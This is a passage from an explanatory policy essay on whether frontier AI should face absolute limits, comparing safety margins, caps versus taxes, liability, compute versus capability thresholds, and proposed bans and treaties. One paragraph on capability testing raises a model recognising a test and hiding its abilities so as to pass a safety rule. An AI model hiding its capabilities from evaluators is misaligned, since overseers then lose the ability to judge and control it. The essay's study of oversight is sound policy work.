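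These distributions are assumptions, and changing their shape matters even more than changing their width. If the danger point were equally likely to be any number of FLOP between 10^26 and 10^30, instead of equally likely to lie in each tenfold step, there would be a 90% chance that it lies above 10^29. Accepting a 1% risk would then allow training with about 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the safe level.

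Tenfold steps are probably the better choice for AI. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites experiments in which performance follows a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase multiplies performance by about the same factor. But this doesn't show that danger is equally likely to begin in each tenfold increase. A legislature that wrote a 10% margin into law would be relying on a guess about how likely danger is to begin at each level of compute.

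### When it pays to stop short

A coastal aquifer holds fresh water underground beside the sea. Pumping too much may lower the water level past a critical point and let seawater in, which can ruin the aquifer. In *Endangered aquifers*, Tsur and Zemel (2002) work out how much a manager should pump.

If the manager knows the critical level, the best policy is to stop just above it and then pump only as much as rain replaces, so that the water lasts indefinitely. The policy is the same whether the seawater would destroy the aquifer or merely cost money to remove. If developers knew exactly where AI became dangerous, a limit just below that point would be similarly easy to defend.

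When the manager doesn't know the critical level, there is a range of water levels at which the manager should not pump any lower. The current level must be safe, since no seawater has come in. Going slightly lower would provide more water but might let seawater in. The manager should stop wherever the expected loss from going slightly lower is greater than the gain. The width of the range depends on the expected damage if seawater came in immediately.

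In *Accounting for global warming risks*, Tsur and Zemel (1996) found the same pattern for greenhouse gases. Within a range of pollution levels, countries should emit only as much as nature removes. If they start outside the range, they should move to its nearer end. A planner who ignored the risk would instead aim for one level, whatever the starting point.

The right place to stop depends partly on history. Suppose one government starts regulating AI when the largest model has used 10^26 FLOP, and another starts at 10^27, after a risky step that happened to go well. Both might be right to stop where they are, even if they have the same values and began with the same beliefs about where danger lies. The second government has no reason to go back, because it now knows that 10^27 is safe, but the good outcome doesn't show that the step was worth the risk.

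This reasoning holds only if standing still is safe. If a nearby source of pollution is spreading and threatens the aquifer too, no pumping policy is perfectly safe. *Endangered aquifers* finds that the range of stopping points then shrinks to isolated levels. For AI, the outside danger could come from models already in use or from a secret project in another country.

*Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) shows that a lasting danger can even lead people to use a resource faster. In its main example, a manager leaves fish in the sea as long as an extra tonne produces enough new fish each year to match the interest rate, say 3%. If there is also a 1% chance each year that all the fish will die, whatever the manager does, the required return rises to 4%. The manager then catches more now, because fish left in the sea may die anyway.

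If a larger stock makes a collapse less likely, the manager has a reason to hold back as well. The required return becomes

3% + 1% − (yearly catch × fall in risk per extra tonne)/(3% + 1%).

Suppose the catch is 100 tonnes a year. If 1,000 extra tonnes of fish in the sea would cut the yearly risk by half a percentage point, the required return is 2.75%, and the manager fishes less than if there were no danger. If the extra fish would cut the risk by only a quarter of a point, the required return is about 3.4%, and the manager fishes more.

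The result is clearer when the fish survive but grow more slowly after the shift. The manager should then always be more cautious if fishing raises the risk, and should change nothing if it doesn't. Human extinction is more like a total collapse of the fish stock, for which Polasky and colleagues find no general answer. Someone who expects a rival to build a dangerous system anyway has a similar reason to take the benefits of AI while they last. That reason is weaker the more a limit would reduce the risk.

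### A cap or a tax?

A government could cap compute at its chosen limit, or tax it heavily enough that companies chose to stop there. Both methods would produce the same result if the government knew exactly how much compute was worth to the companies. In 1974, Martin Weitzman asked which method works better when the government doesn't know this.

Suppose a regulator wants a company to use 1,000 units of compute and sets a tax to achieve this. Each extra unit is worth $1 less to the company than the one before. If compute turns out to be worth $10 more per unit than the regulator thought, the company will use 1,010 units. How much this matters depends on how quickly the harm rises:

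- If each extra unit does 20 cents more harm than the one before, the best amount is now about 1,008 units. The tax wastes less than $2 compared with that, while a cap at 1,000 would waste about $42.
- If each extra unit does $5 more harm than the one before, the best amount is about 1,002 units. The tax wastes about $208 and the cap only about $8.

Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, expresses the advantage of a price over a fixed quantity as

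Δ = σ²(C″ + B″)/(2C″²).

For AI, B would be the harm avoided by holding back and C the profits given up. C″ is the rate at which the cost of each further unit of restraint rises. B″ is the rate at which the benefit of each further unit changes, and it is negative because that benefit falls. σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the cost. A cap is better when the benefit of each further unit falls faster than its cost rises.

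One of his examples is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price for each flight would bring in the cheapest planes, but might bring too few and end in disaster. He thought it was unwise to "fool around" with prices in such cases.

Passing a known danger point by even one unit could be disastrous, but when nobody knows where the point is, the expected harm rises more gradually. *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* (2012) illustrates this with a variable that has a threshold near 0.5. Keeping the variable from rising from 0.49 to 0.51 is certain to prevent the bad outcome if the threshold is known exactly, but lowers the probability of that outcome by only 4% if it isn't.

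In the FLOP example, each doubling of compute adds 7.5 percentage points of risk, so expected harm rises by a constant amount with each doubling. On that scale, a tax is better than a cap under Weitzman's formula, so supporters of a cap can't assume that the possibility of a sudden catastrophe makes a cap the better choice.

The tax, like an advance charge for extinction risk, would in practice be a ban. At Jones's figure of $10 million per life, the lives of eight billion people are worth $80 quadrillion, so 7.5 percentage points of risk should cost about $6 quadrillion. A cap would achieve the same result more simply.

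Uncertainty about how strongly producers respond to a price also favours a cap. Weitzman found that the greater this uncertainty, the more attractive a fixed quantity becomes. He found that prices do better when many independent producers supply the same thing, because the cheapest can do more and the others less. That helps when cutting smoke from a hundred factories, but not if one oversized model can kill everyone, since restraint by four AI companies can't make up for a fifth that goes too far.

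A tax on all compute could make AI less safe, because safety research uses compute too. Jensen and colleagues model companies that divide their compute between performance and safety. Suppose that doubling the compute for both multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 1.2. A tax that made companies cut back on both would then increase the danger. If the doubling multiplied the odds by 0.7, because stronger systems were much harder to control, the tax would reduce the danger. A cap on the size of training runs avoids this problem as long as companies can still use as much compute as they like for safety research.

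Weitzman didn't think either a price or a cap was always better. If the government could adjust the price or cap continually and companies responded at once, the choice would hardly matter. He also noted that an agency able to change a price easily might give in to special interests. The same could happen with a cap that officials were free to move.

### When the injurer could never pay

Liability law also puts a price on danger, but a developer usually pays after the harm, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so a developer with $1 trillion stands to lose no more from causing $100 trillion of damage than from causing $1 trillion.

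In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) accepts that ordinary damages fail in such cases and proposes making developers pay for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The ordinary damages are $10 million. If the court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk was $2 billion. Divided among the 100 victims, this would give each a further $20 million in punitive damages.

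This could make developers more careful about catastrophes that cost billions or even a trillion dollars. It works less well for extinction. If extinction is valued at $80 quadrillion, a 0.2% risk would lead to damages of $160 trillion. A company worth $4 trillion could pay for a risk of one in 20,000 at most. Above that level, a slightly dangerous system and an extremely dangerous one would both bankrupt the company, so the law would give it no further reason to choose the safer one.

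The method also depends on near misses. If only one in ten equally dangerous systems caused a smaller accident first, developers would expect to pay for only a tenth of the risk they imposed, unless courts multiplied the damages by ten. Weil acknowledges that liability works badly without such warnings. American courts would also have to change their practice, since they normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to let them greatly exceed the ordinary damages.

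Weil would also require developers to buy more insurance as their systems gained dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor set aside enough money of its own couldn't deploy its system, so the rule comes close to a licence. But no insurer could pay for an extinction either, and a requirement that applies at deployment would come too late if a system escaped during training.

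Weil prefers liability but doubts that any regulation short of a global ban on models above a certain capability would guarantee safety. This supports a hard limit only if guaranteed safety is worth the ban's drawbacks.

### A speed limit that moves

Slowing development helps if people use the time to find out where danger begins or to prepare for it. A slower pace alone doesn't make a fixed danger point safer to pass. If danger begins at 10^28 FLOP, a developer who gets there in ten years passes the same point as one who gets there in a year.

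In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish two ways of learning about a technology. People learn by doing when they build or use more of it and see what happens. They learn by waiting when its effects emerge with time alone, such as a side effect that takes years to appear. Learning by doing may expose the world to irreversible harm, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

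In one model, a technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. The further a developer takes it, the more society gains if it is good and loses if it is bad. The developer can stop but can't go back. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares less about the losses or gains more from success than the regulator does.

The regulator's best policy is to cap the level of the technology at each date. The developer pays nothing below the cap and faces an unlimited penalty above it. The regulator sets the cap by working out what level it would choose if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information. The cap depends on what the regulator learns as the technology grows and time passes.

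In their first theorem, the regulator doesn't know what extra information the developer has or how much the developer's interests differ from society's in the way described. Of all the taxes, caps and combinations they consider, this cap gives society the best guaranteed result despite this uncertainty.

Suppose, for example, that society gains 10 if the technology is good and loses 100 if it is bad, while the developer gains the same 10 but loses only 20. Society should go ahead if the chance that the technology is bad is below 9%, but the developer will want to if it is below 33%. Any evidence that persuades the developer to hold back would therefore persuade society too. The regulator can leave the developer free to go slower than the cap and needs only to stop it from going faster.

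The second theorem concerns whether a regulator will keep to the policy it announces, since it may later find that a different one would be better. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the cap is the only policy that gives the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to switch. At every later point, no other policy would do at least as well in all cases and better in some. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that both results still hold if a bad technology can become good with time, for example through safety research.

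These results support a hard limit, which a company can't pay to exceed, but not an absolute one. The unlimited penalty is a way to control the developer and doesn't mean the harm is infinitely bad. The cap comes from ordinary expected payoffs, so good news about safety or larger expected benefits can raise it. The guarantee also covers only uncertainty about the developer. The regulator still needs its own estimate of how likely the technology is to be bad, and nobody has a reliable one for frontier AI.

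Koh and Sanguanmoo say the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and building them has taught people a lot. That fairly describes what happened, but it is weak evidence about the risk at the time. In the FLOP example, a step with a 25% chance of catastrophe would still avoid catastrophe three times out of four.

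Learning by doing is also limited when the risk is extinction, because people can learn from a system that fails badly only if they survive. Useful experiments test weaker models, or a strong model under tight control, in ways that reveal something about more dangerous systems.

### Gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) also recommends moving slowly, but it is about how quickly industries adopt a technology, not how powerful developers make it. In its model, a new technology raises economic growth but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some of the industries that have adopted it can't switch back.

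One analysis assumes a 20% chance that a disaster will eventually happen and that, if one is coming, it will arrive after 20 years on average. The 20% is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because it also covers lesser harms. Under these assumptions, each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is still to come, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

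Industries should adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least harm, and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. In one example, the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, a disaster would cost between one and five times an industry's output, and half the industries couldn't switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology raises growth to 3.8%.

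A more productive technology should spread more slowly, partly because more capable systems do more damage when people misuse them. Faster growth also gives the distant future more weight, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a tax on each industry equal to the expected harm that its companies ignore would lead them to adopt the technology at the right time, without a cap on the technology itself. If such detailed taxes weren't practical, a government could ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until a set date. A single tax rate for everyone might fail, because the most harmful uses can also be the most profitable. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-written disinformation that badly damaged democracy.

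In Acemoglu and Lensman's model in *Technology Speed Limits*, people learn at the same rate however many industries use the technology, so they lose no information by waiting. The main difference with frontier AI is that some dangers may become visible only when people build and test stronger systems. If so, a complete stop would also stop people from learning about those dangers.

Their results apply less directly to extinction. They assume that society values a dollar of damage the same as a dollar of lost output, and note that this may not hold for existential risk. In the disaster they model, people also survive and abandon the technology where they can. Slower adoption wouldn't help much if a single system in a laboratory could end the world before any industry used it.

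### A margin, a slower pace or a permanent stop?

A safety margin makes most sense when the danger comes from going further and the current level is fairly safe. Its size should depend on the accepted risk and the range of plausible danger points. A margin also has political drawbacks, since laboratory experiments suggest that groups cooperate less when they don't know where a threshold lies.

Slowing development is worthwhile only if the extra time produces evidence or protection, so a government that does so should also pay for safety research and give outside testers access to existing models. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* similarly recommends that governments, by default, update their rules for new technologies as knowledge grows.

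Uncertainty can justify stopping altogether, possibly for a long time. If a 25% chance of catastrophe is too high for the first step, later steps are worse, and waiting alone doesn't improve the odds. But a stop based on uncertainty should end if people learn enough. Suppose new tests proved that danger couldn't begin below 10^28 FLOP, but didn't change the relative likelihood of the possible starting points above that. A government that had not yet used up its 1% risk could then raise the limit to about 1.05 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 95 times the old one.

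A supporter of an absolute threshold could accept that increase, because it would be based on evidence about safety rather than a promise of profit. The same person would have to refuse any increase that relied on larger economic benefits, even if the danger point was as uncertain as before. Uncertainty about where danger begins gives no reason to treat the two cases differently, since a higher benefit and a lower risk both favour going further in a calculation of expected payoffs.

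## Should the line be drawn in compute or in capability?

A limit that nobody may cross for profit must meet three requirements that a reporting threshold can do without. Officials must be able to check it before a dangerous system exists, it must stay tied to the danger as technology changes, and it must be hard for a company with billions of dollars at stake to dispute. A compute limit is easy to check early and hard to dispute, but within a few years the amount of compute may no longer indicate how dangerous a system is. A capability limit stays tied to the danger, but capability is hard to measure, and testers usually need a finished system.

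### What outsiders can know about compute

Companies already forecast a large run's training compute from the model's design and the amount of data, because the run will occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). A regulator can therefore refuse permission before the run begins.

Outsiders can also check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. An Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, performs at most about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Training with 10^26 FLOP would therefore take at least 530,000 chip-weeks, or about half a year on 20,000 chips. A data-centre owner can use a customer's bill, which shows how many chips the customer used and for how long, to calculate the most compute the run could have involved.

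Governments still rely on what companies report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU, the United States and Britain had an independent technical way to verify those reports. Software can recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who are trying to hide their training. Chips that securely counted their own operations would provide better evidence. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

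### How better algorithms erode a cap

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a cap of 10^26 FLOP permits systems that would once have taken

10^26 × r^t FLOP.

With a threefold fall each year, the cap permits after four years what once took about 8 × 10^27 FLOP.

Threefold a year is roughly the standard estimate for 2012 to 2023, but more recent estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter by the researcher Anson Ho, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, including improvements made after the main training run. Ho thinks there is an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, developers could after four years stay under the cap and achieve what once took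 10^30 FLOP.

In the earlier example, danger began somewhere between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP. Under a fixed cap of 10^26, developers could legally pass through that whole range in four years. The 10% safety margin that corresponded to a 1% risk would last about two weeks.

Other estimates of the yearly fall in compute needed for a given capability vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a fall of only 1.6 times when data and model size stay the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about six times. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute and finds 16 to 60 times.

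| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed capability | What a 10^26 FLOP cap permits after four years, in the original terms |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 7 × 10^26 |
| Standard estimate for 2012–2023 | 3 times | 8 × 10^27 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1.3 × 10^29 |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 10^30 |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 7 × 10^30 to 1.3 × 10^33 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's figure leaves out gains from better data, which developers could still make under a cap. The evidence is also poor, because companies often keep their training compute secret and few tests stay useful long enough to show a trend.

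A cap on compute might slow the algorithmic progress that would weaken it. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), many of the measured gains in efficiency may come from using more compute. Some improvements save more compute as models grow. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 6 times less compute than an older design in small experiments and 26 times less in experiments 30 times larger. If developers couldn't train larger models, gains of this kind would stop growing.

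*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a breakdown of progress from 2012 to 2023 in which only a 2.6-fold gain, or about 9% a year, was independent of scale. At that rate, after four years a 10^26 FLOP cap would permit only what once took 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. But the experiments behind this estimate used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated from them to models 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the previous year although training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the likelier explanation. A government would be unwise to rely on the 9% figure, which is the lowest estimate.

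A fixed cap would still slow progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a tenfold efficiency gain, this is equivalent to using 50 times more compute each year. A fixed cap would remove the fivefold growth but leave the tenfold gain. It would therefore delay developers, whereas an absolute threshold is supposed to stop them from reaching the danger at all.

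### Ability that the training figure leaves out

Developers can also improve a model by giving it more computing power when people use it, for example by letting it reason for longer. Ord (2025) reports in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that ten times more compute during use often helps as much as three to ten times more in the main training run. The gains are largest for problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and many methods stop helping after a point. Even so, two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

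Further training after the main run can also make a model more capable. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. But they recommend counting only the main run, because later adjustments are frequent and usually add little to total compute. That is reasonable for a rule that only requires paperwork, but under a ban with a 10% safety margin, an uncounted gain equivalent to 20 times the training compute could be disastrous.

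A model can also acquire much of its ability from another model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that learned from a larger one called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's measured ability with 3% of the training compute. That 3% does not include the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* propose counting the computing power for training and use together, by tracing the computations behind a system's output. That would track the danger more closely, but a regulator would need far more information than a data-centre bill provides. Ord points out that a threshold that includes use would regulate dangerous uses instead of dangerous objects. It would also lose one advantage of a limit on training compute, which can be checked before training starts, because nobody can know then how much computing power later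 users will use.

### Hooker's critique

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support any fixed threshold. Small models now often outperform much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily beats BLOOM 176B with less than 5% as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Hooker adds that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale.

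The comparison with BLOOM is about model size, and a small model trained on a lot of data can use more compute than its size suggests. But the compute needed for a given ability has fallen rapidly, which supports Hooker's main point.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in training, which tends to make the model more capable, which tends to make it riskier, but each link is loose. They argue that compute should therefore serve only as an "initial filter". Cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the same two-stage system, in which compute determines which models are examined and test results determine whether companies may release them. Bommasani and colleagues also say that regulators shouldn't use compute alone.

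This is a good answer for the thresholds now in force, which mostly require companies to test and report.

### Can a filter carry an absolute ban?

Suppose 100 planned models exceed a compute line and five of them are dangerous. Requiring tests above the line would create some unnecessary work for 95 companies, while a ban would deprive the world of 95 harmless systems. Missing a dangerous model below the line matters even more. Other safeguards remain in place if the line only triggers reporting, but a ban that misses a dangerous model may have failed at its only purpose.

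Heim and Koessler advise setting higher thresholds for stricter requirements, so that fewer harmless models fall under them. But uncertainty about where danger begins is a reason to set a low threshold with a wide margin. A supporter of an absolute threshold can consistently choose a low one, because lost profits from harmless systems are the kind of cost that an absolute threshold disregards, but they can't disregard dangerous systems that fall below it. In an absolute ban, it is therefore tolerable that a compute threshold catches too many systems, but not that erosion makes it catch too few.

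The low line would also forbid more projects over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Those forecasts assume no ban, but they suggest how many developers would want an exemption.

Tests can show that a model is safe enough to release, but only after it has been trained. A ban on release can therefore use a compute filter followed by a capability test, while a ban on training has to rely on compute or on a prediction of the model's capabilities.

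### Testing what a system can do

One clear advantage of drawing the line in capability is that better algorithms don't make it obsolete. If a system that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon is dangerous, it is dangerous however little compute it took to train. The danger can still fall if society gets better at stopping such attacks.

The main problem with a capability line is that testers may discover a forbidden ability only after someone has created it, whereas a compute cap can stop a training run before it starts. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) explains why deleting the model might not solve this. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it. The weights of a leading open model occupy about one terabyte and are easy to copy. A government might delete every copy and still be unable to prove this to a rival. Monitoring would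 then have to cover small computers as well as large data centres.

Developers could test a model at intervals during training and stop before it reached the line. This works best if ability rises gradually. Heim and Koessler note that abilities sometimes jump, or appear to jump because a test counts only complete success. A model that fails every ten-step problem in a set may be getting only one step wrong in each.

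Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Ho and colleagues note that scores often change with the instructions a model receives, the software around it and the computing power it may use. Passing a test proves that the model has an ability, but failing may mean only that the testers didn't find the right method, and later users will have more time to look for it. Regulators would need to let testers retrain the model and give it powerful tools, and then leave a margin for abilities the testers missed.

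A model that recognises a test could hide its abilities, which would make a safety rule that depends on a poor score easy to defeat. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, though this isn't evidence that it hid any abilities.

Many companies have promised to pause or add safeguards if their models reach certain capabilities. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warns that capability evaluations are "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

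### How quickly models pass a fixed score

A legislature could avoid arguments about particular tests by using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on a single scale. In mid-September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI's previous generation, with 162. A ban on models scoring above 163 would have allowed Sol but outlawed the two leading models.

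Scores also keep rising before a law takes effect. New York's frontier AI law first passed in June 2025 and applies from January 2027, about 19 months later. Ho and colleagues, whose method the index uses, found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their original scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that pace, scores would rise by about one and a half times that gap in 19 months. A limit set when the law first passed would have to be far above the scores of existing models, or the law would force companies to withdraw systems that millions of people already used.

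A combined score also depends on which tests go into it, so companies could dispute which abilities should count. In September, GPT-6 Astra had the higher overall score, but Claude Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. A line at 165 would have banned GPT-6 Astra under the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 under the software engineering index.

Ho and colleagues accept that no single number can fully describe what a model can do. A better legal test might be based on a few specific dangerous abilities, but each ability would need its own measurements and experts willing to defend them.

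### Turning a capability into a compute cap

A regulator could define the danger as a capability and use compute to predict when a model would reach it. The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for AI companies, partly does this. It sets cautious score thresholds on simple tests and requires stricter measures for models that exceed them. The developer also uses its models' results to forecast how much training compute a model would need to exceed those thresholds.

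Ho and colleagues use an equation that shows how such a conversion could work. They write capability C as

C = k log F + b,

where F is training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If the law forbids any capability above C*, the most compute it can allow is

F* = e^((C* − b)/k).

As algorithms improve, b rises and the compute cap, F*, falls. If b rises by 0.297 a year and k is 0.168, which are the paper's central figures, the cap has to fall to about a sixth of its previous level each year.

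This design gives a regulator a number to enforce before training and ties that number to a danger that can be tested for. Its weakness is that the conversion from capability to compute is uncertain. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of models, the yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given capability ranged from 4 to 20 times. After four years, regulators using the lowest and highest estimates would set caps more than 600 times apart. The equation also assumes that the next model will follow the same pattern as earlier ones, which Hooker doubts.

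### Rules for lowering the cap

Hooker would replace a fixed number with a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine several measures in a risk index. A percentile threshold suits a filter, because officials would always examine the most advanced models, but it would be a poor absolute limit. If every company built more dangerous systems, the threshold would rise with them, and the law would permit systems it had previously forbidden.

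A legislature could instead lower the cap on a schedule. Suppose it cuts a cap of 10^26 FLOP to a third of its level each year, but the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold each year. After four years, the cap would permit systems that once took about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP, 120 times the intended limit. If it instead cuts the cap tenfold each year and the compute needed falls only 1.6-fold, then after four years the cap would forbid systems that once took only about 1/1,500 of the original limit. A supporter of an absolute threshold would prefer cutting too fast to cutting too slowly, but it would stop a great deal of harmless work.

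A rapidly falling cap also becomes harder to enforce. After four tenfold cuts it would be 10^22 FLOP, which a single A100 could perform in about a year. Inspectors can find 20,000 chips in a data centre much more easily than one chip in an office. Barnett expects compute limits would eventually stop working if progress continued, for example once one consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. He therefore thinks governments that wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict research into more efficient methods. A ban that at first covered only a few enormous training runs would then also limit what scientists may investigate.

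Lifland and colleagues suggest rules that don't require knowing how many FLOP are dangerous. A government could require companies to spend all their compute on serving outside users, which would temporarily stop them from improving their best models. A milder version might reserve 70% for outside users and 25% for safety work that others can inspect, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The stricter rule avoids having to set a threshold, and people could keep using existing systems. The milder version only slows development, and 5% of a growing supply of chips can still train a more powerful model each year.

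### Is a moving line still absolute?

An AI limit can be absolute even if its threshold changes, provided it changes only to keep the danger within a fixed bound. The weight limit on a bridge works this way. Engineers may lower it as the steel corrodes and raise it again after repairs, but no lorry driver can exceed it by showing that the cargo is valuable. A fixed compute cap would do less to contain the danger, because it would permit more dangerous systems every year.

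The important question is which reasons the law accepts for moving the line. Heim and Koessler list several reasons to raise a compute threshold. One is evidence that the models it covers pose little risk. Another is that cheaper computing would bring smaller companies under the rules and make compliance more burdensome. A law that sets an absolute limit could allow the threshold to rise for the first reason but not the second.

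That distinction is easier to write into a law than to apply. Credible estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year, so officials who wanted to help the industry could choose a low one and call it a safety judgment. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act lets the authorities update its threshold but contains no formula for doing so. A schedule that lowered the cap by default would leave less room for pressure, especially if anyone seeking a slower reduction had to produce evidence of safety. Officials would still have to judge that evidence, but they could refuse to consider financial losses from idle data centres.

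## What absolute limits have been proposed in law and treaty?

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and legislators have drafted several outright bans on frontier AI development, but none has become law. Some define the limit by compute and others by capability. Most would allow development to resume once it was safe enough. The main exception is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill from September 2026, which would ban superintelligence permanently.

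### From a six-month pause to a conditional ban

The open letter of March 2023 asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. Because the limit held developers at the level they had already reached, nobody needed to know how powerful a system had to be before it became dangerous. But the pause could end after six months even if nobody had learned how to build stronger systems safely.

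The 2025 statement, whose supporters include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, replaced the date with two conditions. It said governments should prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes these conditions.

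A ban with conditions can still be absolute. Suppose economists showed that superintelligence would make everyone a hundred times richer, and most voters wanted to build it. The ban would stay in place, because scientists would still have to agree that superintelligence was safe. The statement also says only that the ban should not end before both conditions are met, so a government could keep it for longer.

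Economic interests could still influence how people apply the conditions. The statement doesn't define what probability of catastrophe counts as safe. If scientists had to agree that the risk was below Russell's one in 100 million, the ban might never end, since no current method could show this. If 1% were enough, the public would be deciding whether the benefits were worth a 1% risk, which is the kind of trade an absolute threshold is supposed to exclude. Many leading AI researchers also work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban, so it would matter who counted towards the consensus.

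### Caps on compute

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty in 2023 whose main provision was a global compute cap. Countries would forbid anyone to develop an AI system above an agreed "moratorium threshold". In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti calls for a ban on superintelligence itself and wants governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

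Aguirre proposed two caps in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Nobody could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, or run one at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. About 100,000 modern chips working together at full speed would reach the second cap, and at that rate they would reach the training cap in just under four months.

The cap on running models would stop a developer from getting around the training cap by giving a permitted model unlimited computing power after training. But someone could still run many separate copies, each below the limit, so officials would have to decide when cooperating copies count as one system.

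Systems above Aguirre's caps would stay illegal until countries agreed to lift the caps. His case for a ban depends partly on how many of AI's benefits people can get without such systems. If most cures needed superhuman general-purpose systems, his argument would be weaker, though he could still say that the cures should wait.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposed a much lower limit in its draft *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24. GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about 20 times the limit. People could keep using existing AI that was safe.

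MIRI's draft would also require countries to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so the owner of an unmonitored cluster could not break the ban quickly. The same cluster could perform 10^22 operations in about a week, which makes the lower threshold much easier to evade.

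The draft would also prohibit some research, including work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This addresses the problem that better algorithms weaken compute limits. If the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold a year, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP could do after three years what once took 10^27, the most Aguirre would allow. Banning the research could slow this, but research on algorithms is harder to detect than a data centre.

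MIRI and Aguirre both want to prevent superintelligence, but Aguirre's limit would allow a thousand times as much training compute as MIRI's. The gap illustrates the uncertainty about where to set the threshold. MIRI's limit leaves a larger safety margin but forbids many more harmless systems.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on September 23, 2026. It would forbid anyone to build or deploy artificial superintelligence, which it defines in two ways, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*:

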